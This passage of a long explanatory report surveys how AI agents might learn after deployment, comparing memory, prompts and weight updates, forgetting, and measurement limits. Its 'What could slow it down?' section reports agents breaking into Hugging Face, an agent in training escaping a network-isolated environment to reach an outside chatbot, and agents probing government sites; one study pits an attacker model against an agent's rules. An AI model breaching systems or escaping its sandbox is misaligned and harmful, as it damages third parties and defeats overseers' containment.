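Suppose the first question is how many electronics products cost more than $50. The agent finds the right table and asks for prices above 50, but gets almost every row. It looks at a few prices, sees values such as 1999 and concludes that they are in cents. It then searches again for prices above 5000. It has used six queries, so its reward is 9/15 = 0.6. The next session's question is about the average price of electronics with poor reviews. An agent that kept nothing from the first session has to find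 the table and the units again, but one that kept the lesson may need only one query, for a reward of 14/15 = 0.93.

The agent can carry the lesson into the second session in several ways:

- **Long context.** The prompt includes the full record of the first session, dead ends and all.
- **A memory file.** The agent saves one line, such as "electronics prices are in cents".
- **Revised instructions.** The agent adds a rule to the instructions it loads every time, such as "check the units of a price column before filtering on it". This rule also helps with other databases.
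- **A stored skill.** The agent saves a short program that finds the right table and converts the prices to dollars.

Halfway through the 40 questions, some database tables get new names and some columns get new formats. A renamed table causes an error, which the agent will notice. But if electronics prices switch from cents to dollars, the saved program still divides them by 100 and reports that a $30 product costs 30 cents. Asawa and colleagues found that leading models often stuck to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

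### How much do agents gain with frozen weights?

A strong model can score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues compare each system with the same system starting afresh on every question. Their measure is

gain = (r_memory − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh),

where r is the average reward. A system that scores 0.5 afresh and 0.6 with its memory, when the maximum is 1, has captured 20% of the possible improvement.

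The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, captured 25.4% on average over six fields that included software, disease forecasting and a strategy game. The same model captured 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. A system that maintains a playbook of lessons captured 8.6% and cost the most to run. Keeping everything worked better than choosing what to keep, which suggests that the models were poor at judging what a later session would need.

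Agents can learn more from a failure if they also note what else they came across. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a method called ECHO. In one example, an agent searches simulated rooms for a grey key and fails to pick it up, but sees a grey star on the way. ECHO has the model write directions to the star, which help if the agent later has to find it.

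In these rooms, ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than an ordinary agent without memory achieved and 42% higher than the next best method achieved. In a simulated office, where the agent had to ask colleagues for information, ECHO was 4.6% less accurate than a method that writes general reflections after each attempt, but it used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the ordinary agent. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and the large gain came in a setting where the ordinary agent did badly.

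*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of notes and weights. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, four series of related tasks. One version kept records of its successful attempts in the prompt until the space ran out. Another trained its weights by reinforcement learning, comparing 16 attempts at each task. A third did both. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so the scores measure what it had learned from earlier ones.

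| Tasks | No learning | Weights only | Records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a Python library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Organizing files through apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Records alone gave more than twice the average gain of weight updates alone, even though the setup favored weight updates by allowing 16 attempts at the same task, which live users rarely do. However, the small number of tasks favored the records, since three of the series had only 21 or 22 tasks to train on. In the database series, which had 44, the two methods did equally well.

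Agents with frozen weights still struggle with longer work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional jobs, each with five linked assignments, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. This score is limited evidence about learning because there was no comparison with an agent that starts afresh. The grading is also strict, since an agent must meet all of the roughly 27 criteria for each assignment. An agent that met each criterion 97% of the time would pass only about 44% of assignments (0.97²⁷), even if it learned well.

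### The case for changing the weights

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a LessWrong essay, compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their past but cannot form new memories. Such people can get by with diaries and whiteboards. The essay accepts that notes, long contexts and better models may likewise be enough in practice, but gives several reasons to expect they won't be.

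Keeping old records in the prompt costs money because the model rereads them on every call. If an agent calls its model 50 times in a session with 100,000 tokens of records in each prompt, the model processes 5 million tokens of records, which costs $1.50 at $0.30 per million. A 1,000-token note would cost only 1.5 cents, but it leaves out most of what happened. Knowledge stored in the weights doesn't lengthen the prompt. However, a server saves money by answering many customers at once with the same weights, and it loses much of that saving if each customer has their own. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, which would reduce the cost of keeping a version for each customer.

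Notes also take up space. An agent that writes 300 tokens of notes in each of 20 sessions a day would fill half of a million-token context in 83 days. Defenders of notes answer that the agent can keep most of them in files and search those when needed, and that a newer model, which will probably arrive within a few months, can condense the old notes. But *REM* (2026) reports that the stored experience of coding agents rarely compounds in practice, and *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with memory lose old abilities as their records pile up.

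A lesson stored in one company's files doesn't help any other company. If 10,000 firms use the same faulty accounting package, each firm's agents have to discover the fault for themselves. A weight update could pass the lesson to everyone, but so could a note that the developer shares with all its customers. The stronger reason to update the weights is that some lessons are too faint for any one agent to notice. If a certain way of opening an email raises the reply rate from 20% to 21%, an analyst would need about 26,000 emails of each kind to detect the difference reliably. An agent couldn't write a note about it after a single session, but a model trained on millions of emails could learn it.

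The hardest argument to settle is that lessons may generalize better when they are trained into the weights. According to the *Overhang* essay, a model probably uses its context to recombine concepts it already has, whereas training can form new ones. Training may also force a model to find what many experiences have in common, because the model cannot store them all word for word. But in the Sokoban experiment with written lessons, the model scored only slightly higher after training on the lessons than with them in its prompt. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learning from the prompt generalized more flexibly than training.

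*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for updating the weights. An agent based on Qwen3-8B had to keep following a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. It met each of 100 situations once, as it would in deployment, and a program scored its answers. The untrained agent kept to the rules 27.2% of the time. With examples from earlier situations in its prompt, it did so 24.1% of the time, and with training, 75.2%.

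These results probably differ from Mirtaheri and colleagues' because the agents had to learn different kinds of lessons. An agent that has to find a thermometer or move a file can copy the steps from an old record, because the thermometer and the file system stay the same. Fallah and colleagues' attacker changed its approach as the agent improved, so old examples described attacks it no longer used. The agent needed a general habit of keeping to its rules, and a prompt full of examples did not produce one. Both experiments used small models, and a larger one might learn the habit from its prompt.

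### Catastrophic forgetting

The main technical objection to frequent weight updates is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in small neural networks in 1989. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on a new task changes them without checking the effect on the other tasks.

Training on a new task can make a model worse at an old one, even when some setting of the weights would solve both. For example, suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. On the old task, the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the model gives. On the new task, the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because x₂ is zero. The model now answers 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new task alone never changes w₂.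 If the developer mixes in old examples, a method called replay, training reaches those weights.

Forgetting is usually measured by comparing a model's score on a task just after learning it with its score at the end of all training. If R_{i,k} is the score on task k after training on task i, and there are K tasks, the average change is

BWT = (1/(K−1)) Σ (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k}),

where the sum covers every task but the last. A negative value means that the model has forgotten.

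*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) applied this test to methods that edit prompts as well as methods that change weights. Qwen3-8B learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved finance scores by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. A developer could avoid this loss by keeping separate notes for each subject instead of repeatedly editing one set of instructions. Only a form of self-distillation, which pulls the model toward its own previous version as it learns, finished all three tasks at or above its starting scores.

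The same pull toward the old version did harm when facts changed. When the researchers used self-distillation to train the models on Wikipedia facts that had changed from month to month, the models' score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning handled the updates better but did badly at predicting share prices, where the reward was mostly noise. Users' reactions are also noisy, so this weakness matters for training on deployment data.

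The best recent evidence on preventing forgetting comes from Han, Song and Park's *A Deafening Silence* (2026). They froze different parts of several models during training and traced most of the damage to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A model uses these embeddings to score each possible next token. A one-line change to the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far each weight moves, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without impairing new learning. This held in all seven settings where training was stable, out of eight that used models of up to 12 billion parameters. In a test on Korean text, combining the change with replay removed 80% of the forgetting.

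This substantially reduces forgetting and takes few extra resources, but without replay, roughly a third to three-fifths of the forgetting remains. Han, Song and Park expect it to help most where the new text uses a small part of the model's vocabulary, and they tested training on text, not on rewards from users. Fallah and colleagues' experiment is closer to deployment. Their agent kept recent sessions and trained on them repeatedly, and its score on earlier situations fell by 4.2 percentage points from its peak, compared with 8.9 points for the agent that learned from its prompt. But the experiment covered one kind of task and did not show whether the agent had become worse at others, such as coding.

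### Does a session teach cause and effect?

A model trained on text may have learned only which things tend to occur together. Learning within a session partly answers this objection. When the agent in the database example changes its filter from 50 to 5000 and gets fewer rows, it has chosen an action and seen the result. It has learned P(rows|do(filter)) for that database, which it could not have learned by reading about other databases.

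But the agent also had to think of cents. Programmers have written a great deal about storing prices in cents, so the model already had the right explanation and only needed to check it. Hu and colleagues say that ECHO relies on the model's general knowledge in the same way, to fill in what the agent never tried. They checked 40 routes that ECHO had written. An agent following them reached the goal in 34 cases, and only two of the six failures came from impossible steps. But walking toward a visible star usually works as expected, so the result is weak evidence about settings where actions have surprising effects.

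Learning within a session therefore requires some general causal understanding. The agent must be able to think of plausible explanations and judge which action would distinguish between them. For software, recorded text supplies many such explanations, and experiments are easy to run. For keeping a difficult client, the text is less specific and the agent can rarely try again.

A single trial can also mislead. Suppose a server fault clears by itself within a minute 30% of the time, and restarting the server does nothing. An agent that restarts it once has a 30% chance of seeing the fault disappear and writing a false note that restarting works, and later sessions may trust it. Requiring three successes in a row would cut the chance to 2.7%, but users are unlikely to wait for three faults before the agent draws a conclusion. Records from many customers would expose the mistake if some agents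 had waited instead of restarting.

Stored experience can even discourage experiments. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents with records in their prompts saved time by searching less for things they already knew, but also skipped checks that each new task required. In one task, the agent had to split an electricity bill and send payment requests to the user's roommates. With records alone, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and looked at the requests after sending them in only one. With both records and reinforcement learning, it succeeded in all 16 and checked the requests in seven. Averages across the other tasks showed the same pattern. The agent got facts about the environment from the records, but it seems to have learned when to test them by training on results.

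Developers could also train an agent to take good notes in simulation before release, without updating its weights afterward. *From Player to Master* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate component that writes memories for a model whose own weights stay frozen. With this component, the model improved more over repeated games than strong alternatives did. The evidence so far comes only from games.

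### What developers have shipped

Commercial products mostly learn outside the weights. The *Overhang* essay describes how Claude and ChatGPT summarize past conversations into a profile of the user, and how coding agents load a file of project instructions at the start of each session. Agents can also open packaged skills when a task calls for them, and condense their own history when the context fills up. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex had fixed procedures for storing memories and skills, but the agents could choose what to keep and reuse within those procedures.

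The *Overhang* essay found no leading model that updated its own weights during use, though it expected techniques for doing so to arrive soon. Its main candidates are two designs from Google researchers. Titans adds a small memory module whose weights change as the model reads, and Hope lets different parts of the model change at different speeds. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as a possible part of future Gemini models. The largest models in published experiments had 760 million parameters for Titans and 1.3 billion for Hope, making them far smaller than the models in commercial agents.

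Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of learning after release. It predicts that memories and revised instructions will spread first, because a person can inspect and reverse them, and that routine weight updates will begin with high-volume, high-value work where the feedback is clear. Cursor's live training fits that description.

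## Could deployment teach what simulated environments cannot, and how soon?

Cursor's live training works on tasks that users repeat millions of times and judge within seconds or hours. Researchers disagree about whether deployment can also teach slower and rarer kinds of work, and whether models need deployment to learn them.

### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most ambitious claims for learning by acting. David Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They expect the data that agents generate by interacting with their environments to "dwarf" the human data used in training today. They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that no existing text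 contains a theorem or treatment that nobody has discovered yet.

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, generated another 100 million by practicing with a proof checker, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

However, a proof checker is a training environment. It gives an exact verdict and starts afresh for each attempt, so AlphaProof shows that practice can take a system beyond human examples, but not that the practice must involve real users. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier systems of this kind mastered closed problems, such as board games, but did not progress to open-ended ones. They think agents can do so by working toward goals over months or years and learning from grounded rewards, which measure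 the results of an action. Experts who rate a health assistant's advice in advance will reward only advice they already think is good. An assistant that learned from the user's sleep and resting heart rate could discover useful advice that the experts would have rated poorly.

Users' opinions can also be grounded in real outcomes. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which a like on the recipe doesn't show. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's satisfaction determine which measurements count toward the reward, so that a little human feedback guides a lot of independent learning.

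A change in a user's resting heart rate is hard to attribute to the assistant's advice, because illness and stress also affect heart rate and a single user offers no comparison group. Silver and Sutton also list likes as a possible signal, but OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings suggests that a plentiful signal isn't necessarily safe to optimize.

### Work that nobody can replay

Dwarkesh Patel argues that models improve quickly only at work that is "grindable", meaning that a developer can run thousands of attempts at once from identical starting points. He uses this to explain why models had improved slowly at computer use, meaning operating websites and programs as a person would. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practicing on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of such sites, and he expects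 computer use to improve quickly once coding models can build them. He also mentions rival explanations, such as a shortage of visual training data, so the slow progress is only suggestive evidence for his argument.

Nobody can copy a jury, a market or an electorate. An agent that starts a business makes thousands of decisions, gets a result years later and can't go back to change one of them. Dwarkesh thinks the most valuable data is in deployment because it reveals what happens inside organizations and where models go wrong. He estimates that a lab uses 30% to 50% of its computing power to run models for users, and complains that this does almost nothing to improve the models.

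Dwarkesh's argument also contains a reason why deployment might not help much yet. Training a model's weights takes enormous numbers of examples. Cursor Tab, for instance, learned one narrow objective from 400 million requests a day, and a single company's agents will never produce that many examples of how its invoices get approved. Dwarkesh therefore identifies the bottleneck as sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example. A person can learn a great deal from one bad client meeting, but training on that meeting would hardly change a model's weights.

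### Can practice in simulation carry over?

Dwarkesh also explains the position he doubts, which he attributes to the AI labs. If a model practices millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, it may develop a general ability to make progress on unfamiliar problems. It could then learn whatever it needs within a session, as coding agents already do. Inefficient training would matter little, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

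Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, has published some evidence of this kind of transfer. It trained an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on simulated office work involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and planning. None of the tasks involved coding, but the model's scores on software engineering benchmarks rose. The training may have taught general habits useful in both settings, such as keeping track of a plan and checking results. However, Surge has a commercial interest in the result. The model also already knew how to code, so the training may have brought out an existing ability instead of creating a new one.

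Agents can also learn a lot from simulation within a single field, such as coding. *FrogNano* (Sordoni, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter coding agent trained by reinforcement learning in about 1,500 software environments, using only synthetic tasks. The training system kept writing new tasks at the limit of what the current checkpoint could learn, which partly answers Silver and Sutton's worry that a fixed method of generating data will soon become too easy. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained only by interacting with its environment. In February 2026, the model topped the public leaderboard of AppWorld, a benchmark of long interactive coding tasks, completing 86.9% of the normal test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones.

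These results make it less likely that developers need live users to improve coding agents. They are much weaker evidence about law or business, because a program could check every task behind them. Simulated office work is also much closer to simulated coding than either is to winning over a hostile regulator.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh that a model may perform worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then runs it on long ones. Dwarkesh takes this as a hint that skills don't fully carry over from short tasks to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) reports a related weakness in agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They often struggle when a task requires exploration, and they adapt inefficiently from trial and error.

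Developers may also be able to fix this in simulation. Meta-reinforcement learning rewards an agent for its performance over several attempts, so an early failure can be worthwhile if it reveals something that helps later. Chen et al. (2026) propose training on long sequences in which the agent alternates between solving a task and updating its notes about the environment. If such methods work on real tasks, agents could learn how to learn in simulation, then use deployment to learn facts that no simulation contains, such as who has to approve an invoice at a particular firm. The three positions would then conflict much less than they seem to.

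### How quickly do results arrive?

A five-hour update cycle, like Cursor's, allows about 1,750 updates a year (8,760 hours divided by 5). If an action's outcome takes 90 days to appear, a developer who waits for it before each update can make only about four updates a year.

The developer could start a new group of tasks every day and, after the first 90 days, update the model daily. But each update would rely on choices the model made three months earlier, and stale records can push training in the wrong direction, as the Tab example showed. Even with overlapping groups, the model would still need 90 days each time to apply a lesson and find out whether it worked before trying again.

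A developer also needs enough results to distinguish an improvement from luck. Suppose each session succeeds or fails, a share p of them succeeds, and the developer tries two versions of the agent on n sessions each. The difference between the two measured success rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

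n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

If users kept 50% of edits before Cursor's 2.28% gain, they would keep 51.14% after it, so d is 0.0114 and n is about 31,000 sessions per version. The number of sessions needed depends heavily on the assumed 50%. With a starting rate of 90%, the developer would need about 3,400 sessions per version, and with 10%, about 277,000. At the 50% rate, a product with a million sessions a day could collect the 62,000 sessions needed for both versions in an hour and a half.

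Now suppose an agent helps with 1,000 legal claims a year, using each of two versions for half of them, and wins about half the claims. With 500 claims per version, only differences of at least about 9 percentage points would show up reliably. Detecting a 5-point improvement would take 1,600 claims per version, or more than three years' work, and most courts would need many more months to decide the last claims.

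This example only illustrates measurement. A model can still improve through many updates that are each too small to detect, as long as they point in the right direction on average. If the judge explains in writing why an argument failed, the model might also learn more from that ruling than from hundreds of verdicts without explanations. But a developer who cannot measure the improvement has to release each new version without knowing whether it is better, which is risky, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

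### Working without a reset

A simulated environment starts every attempt from the same clean state, while a deployed agent inherits half-finished files, its own old notes and other agents' mistakes. According to Voss (2026) in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, Romain Froger and colleagues studied this difference in *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences*. They turned two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and GAIA2, into long sequences of tasks. SWE-Bench Pro consists of coding problems. GAIA2 simulates email, calendars, messaging and shopping, with new messages and events arriving while the agent works (*Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, 2026).

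Froger and colleagues found that agents became less reliable when conversation history, files and earlier errors carried over from task to task. They then trained agents on whole sequences of tasks instead of separate tasks, a method they call sequential reinforcement learning. This made the agents more reliable, even on kinds of tasks they had not trained on. Voss gives no scores, and the paper was still under review in December 2026, so the size of these effects is unclear.

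Other experiments suggest that the loss can be large. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested five leading coding agents starting from the state another agent had left behind. On one set of tasks, their success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than from a clean start, and on another set 21 to 35 points lower. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 72.2% to 20.0%. Coping with problems left by another agent is only part of working in a persistent session, but deployed agents will have to do it all the time.

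Keeping an agent's state between tasks can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents on series of research tasks, with and without a reset between tasks. On average, all five reached useful solutions sooner when they kept their state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also achieved much better final results, but the gains varied widely between agents and kinds of task.

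In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data-analysis sessions, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. They relied more on code they had already written and did less checking. When the researchers reset the environment once partway through, accuracy improved on tasks where the agents had been doing badly and fell where they had been doing well. Some of this change is probably luck, because the researchers grouped tasks by the agents' accuracy without a reset. Even if the reset did nothing, an unlucky run would tend to look better the second time and a lucky run worse.

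The same problem is worse for robots, because somebody has to put the objects back. In *CRONOS* (2026), researchers trained robot-control models with and without regular resets, then had them perform four tasks in a row. Both kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, one model, OpenVLA, succeeded 40% of the time when trained without regular resets and 26% when trained with them, and the relative gap had widened by the fourth task.

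These experiments all took place in simulations or on benchmarks, so developers can apparently prepare agents for long, messy sessions without using real customers. But the problem is far from solved. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews tests in which an agent learns in one continuing world, such as the procedurally generated Jelly Bean World, and concludes that they mainly show how difficult such learning remains.

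### When the world changes

Experience can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents based on six models on tasks they could rarely complete without experience from an earlier task. In some runs, the software had changed since then, so the agent's earlier way of using it no longer worked. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. When the experience was still valid, they succeeded 97% to 100% of the time.

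The agents remembered the content correctly, entering the right participants on the first try in 95% to 100% of runs with out-of-date experience, but they kept using the software in the old way. Ten consistent examples apparently made them more confident in a method that had stopped working. Agents that stored their experience in notes lost 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 53 for those with the earlier task in the conversation. The agents with notes lost less partly because they searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs compared with 2%.

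The same trade-off affects training on stored logs. Suppose an agent handles 500 cases a month with a certain approach, and the approach's true success rate, which is near 50%, drops by one percentage point every month. An estimate from the latest month's cases has a standard error of 2.2 points. Using twelve months of cases reduces the standard error to 0.6 points, but the records are six months old on average, so the estimate is about 6 points too high. The typical error is smallest, at 1.9 points, when the estimate uses about two months of cases.

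A developer with 500,000 cases a month would not face this choice, because one day's cases would be enough. Change is therefore a bigger problem for work that produces fewer cases, and the agent's own actions often cause the change. If an agent cuts a shop's prices and wins customers in March, competitors may match the cut in April, and the lesson from March will be wrong by May.

### Which work could deployment teach first?

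The order below is a rough judgment based on how quickly results arrive, how many similar cases there are and how much harm an experiment can do. The delays for Cursor's two products are their actual training cycles, and the others are assumptions.

| Work | Time until a useful result | Rounds of learning a year | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 2 hours | about 4,400 | Already happening |
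| Whole coding tasks | 5 hours | about 1,750 | Already happening, mostly from users' reactions |
| Customer support | 1 week | 52 | Feasible now where a business shares its records |
| Sales emails | 1 month | 12 | Feasible soon for simple choices |
| Running software systems | 90 days | 4 | Slow, because serious failures are rare |
| Court cases | 2 years | 1 every 2 years | Needs much better sample efficiency |
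| Running a firm | 5 years | 1 every 5 years | Last |

Agents can learn from deployment early in customer support because many customers have similar problems, a wrong answer usually does little harm, and the company can see whether a customer writes again within a week. The main obstacle is that businesses don't allow most of these records to be used for training. A company can also randomize the wording of a sales email without hurting anyone, but a reply is only a proxy for gaining a lasting customer.

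Running software systems is more consequential, and an agent often sees at once whether a release worked. But serious mistakes are rare. If 1% of releases cause a serious failure, detecting an improvement to 0.5% would take about 6,300 releases with each version of the agent.

Learning from court cases will come late because cases are slow and few, and because the other side adapts. If an agent wins with an unusual argument, opposing lawyers will be prepared for it next time. Running a firm combines all of these difficulties. One outcome results from thousands of decisions, and nobody can tell whether the firm would have done better with a different pricing policy.

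An agent can learn from parts of a slow task long before the final result is known. It could find out within days whether a court accepts the format of a filing, or within a month whether customers pay an invoice. But if it trains only on quick results, it may learn behavior that makes later results worse. A sales agent that learns from deals closed this month might offer discounts that bankrupt the firm next year.

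### What could speed it up?

More agents would produce more cases. Voss cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. Ten times as many cases would reduce the smallest detectable difference by a factor of √10, so the legal agent's developer could detect a difference of less than 3 points instead of 9. But courts would not decide cases sooner. If most of the new agents write code, models will learn little from them about anything else.

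With longer tasks, more of the consequences of an agent's actions would occur within a single session. Dwarkesh imagines an agent working with someone for a week and then getting a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If a million people did this all year, the developer would collect 52 million verdicts, about the number of requests Cursor Tab handles in three hours. Each verdict would also have to serve as feedback on a whole week of actions. Longer tasks therefore provide richer experience but make sample efficiency more important.

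Self-distillation is one way to learn more from each session. Dwarkesh suggests applying it to everything a model picked up over a long session instead of to a single user's reply, although this could also train in any wrong conclusions the agent drew.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) offers some evidence that a few failures can teach a lasting lesson. It describes adapters, which are small add-ons to a model's weights, trained on tasks that an agent had failed. The agent solved 18 of 24 workflow tasks on its first try. With three adapters trained on operations tasks, and none on workflow tasks, it solved three of the remaining six. Three tasks are too few to establish much, and a second attempt without the adapters might have solved some of them too, but the method used far fewer examples than Cursor's.

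A more speculative idea, which Dwarkesh calls dreaming, is for the model to build a simulation of a situation it has met at work and practice in it. He points to EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. It plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real game. An Atari game has fixed rules that a program can work out from the screen, whereas a simulated client is only as realistic as what the model has learned about clients. If the simulated clients wrongly prefer long reports, the model will practice writing long reports. It would still need real sessions to correct the simulation, but might need far fewer of them.

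### What could slow it down?

Agents that learn from real systems can also damage them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and then reviewed the other work case by case, which it says caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

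In September, an agent in training escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and stopped them from using tools in other work. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

OpenAI ended its training pause on October 1 and announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It now trains these models without internet access and plans to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports one reason for the caution. OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication,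 and the AI agents it sent to look for weaknesses in these services found some in almost every one.

The restriction prevents OpenAI from training its most capable models by letting them act directly on live websites, but a developer can still learn from deployment by retraining on stored logs in an isolated computer center. Cursor's method would be harder to copy, since a developer that has just had two security incidents is unlikely to release a new version of its most capable model every few hours. The restriction also gives OpenAI more reason to build copies of websites for its agents to practice on, which strengthens the position that simulation is enough.

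Customers may become more cautious too. In a ServiceNow survey that Voss cites, 90% of organizations reported a security incident involving AI agents in the previous year. A company that has had such an incident will probably give its agents fewer permissions, so they will gain less experience of consequential work.

### Forecasts of learning on the job

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton called the transition to the era of experience "imminent" but gave no date, so their forecast is hard to judge. They were partly right. Reinforcement learning now takes up a large share of the effort behind models such as Composer, but most of it happens in simulation. The agents they imagined, which pursue a goal for months and adapt along the way, were not yet a common product by the end of 2026.

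In June 2026, Dwarkesh made a more specific forecast that by the end of 2027, an agent may work alongside a person for a full week, and the base model may then absorb what the agent learned into its weights. Each round would extend the model's skills to related kinds of work, and models would improve mainly through experience after release instead of training before it. He presented this as a possible scenario and gave no probability.

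Several parts of this approach exist separately. Cursor has updated a model from live use every few hours, some models accept more than a million tokens of context, and self-distillation works in small experiments. There is not yet evidence that updates from a modest number of long, varied sessions can improve a large model across many kinds of work without making it worse at others. Developers would also need permission to use the sessions.

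Learning from live use could well spread to more coding products and to customer support by the end of 2027. It is much less likely to become the main way that models improve by then, because only a small part of even Composer's training seems to come from live use. There is even less time to learn from tasks with slow results. If each result took 90 days, a developer who began in December 2026 would complete about four rounds of learning before Dwarkesh's date.
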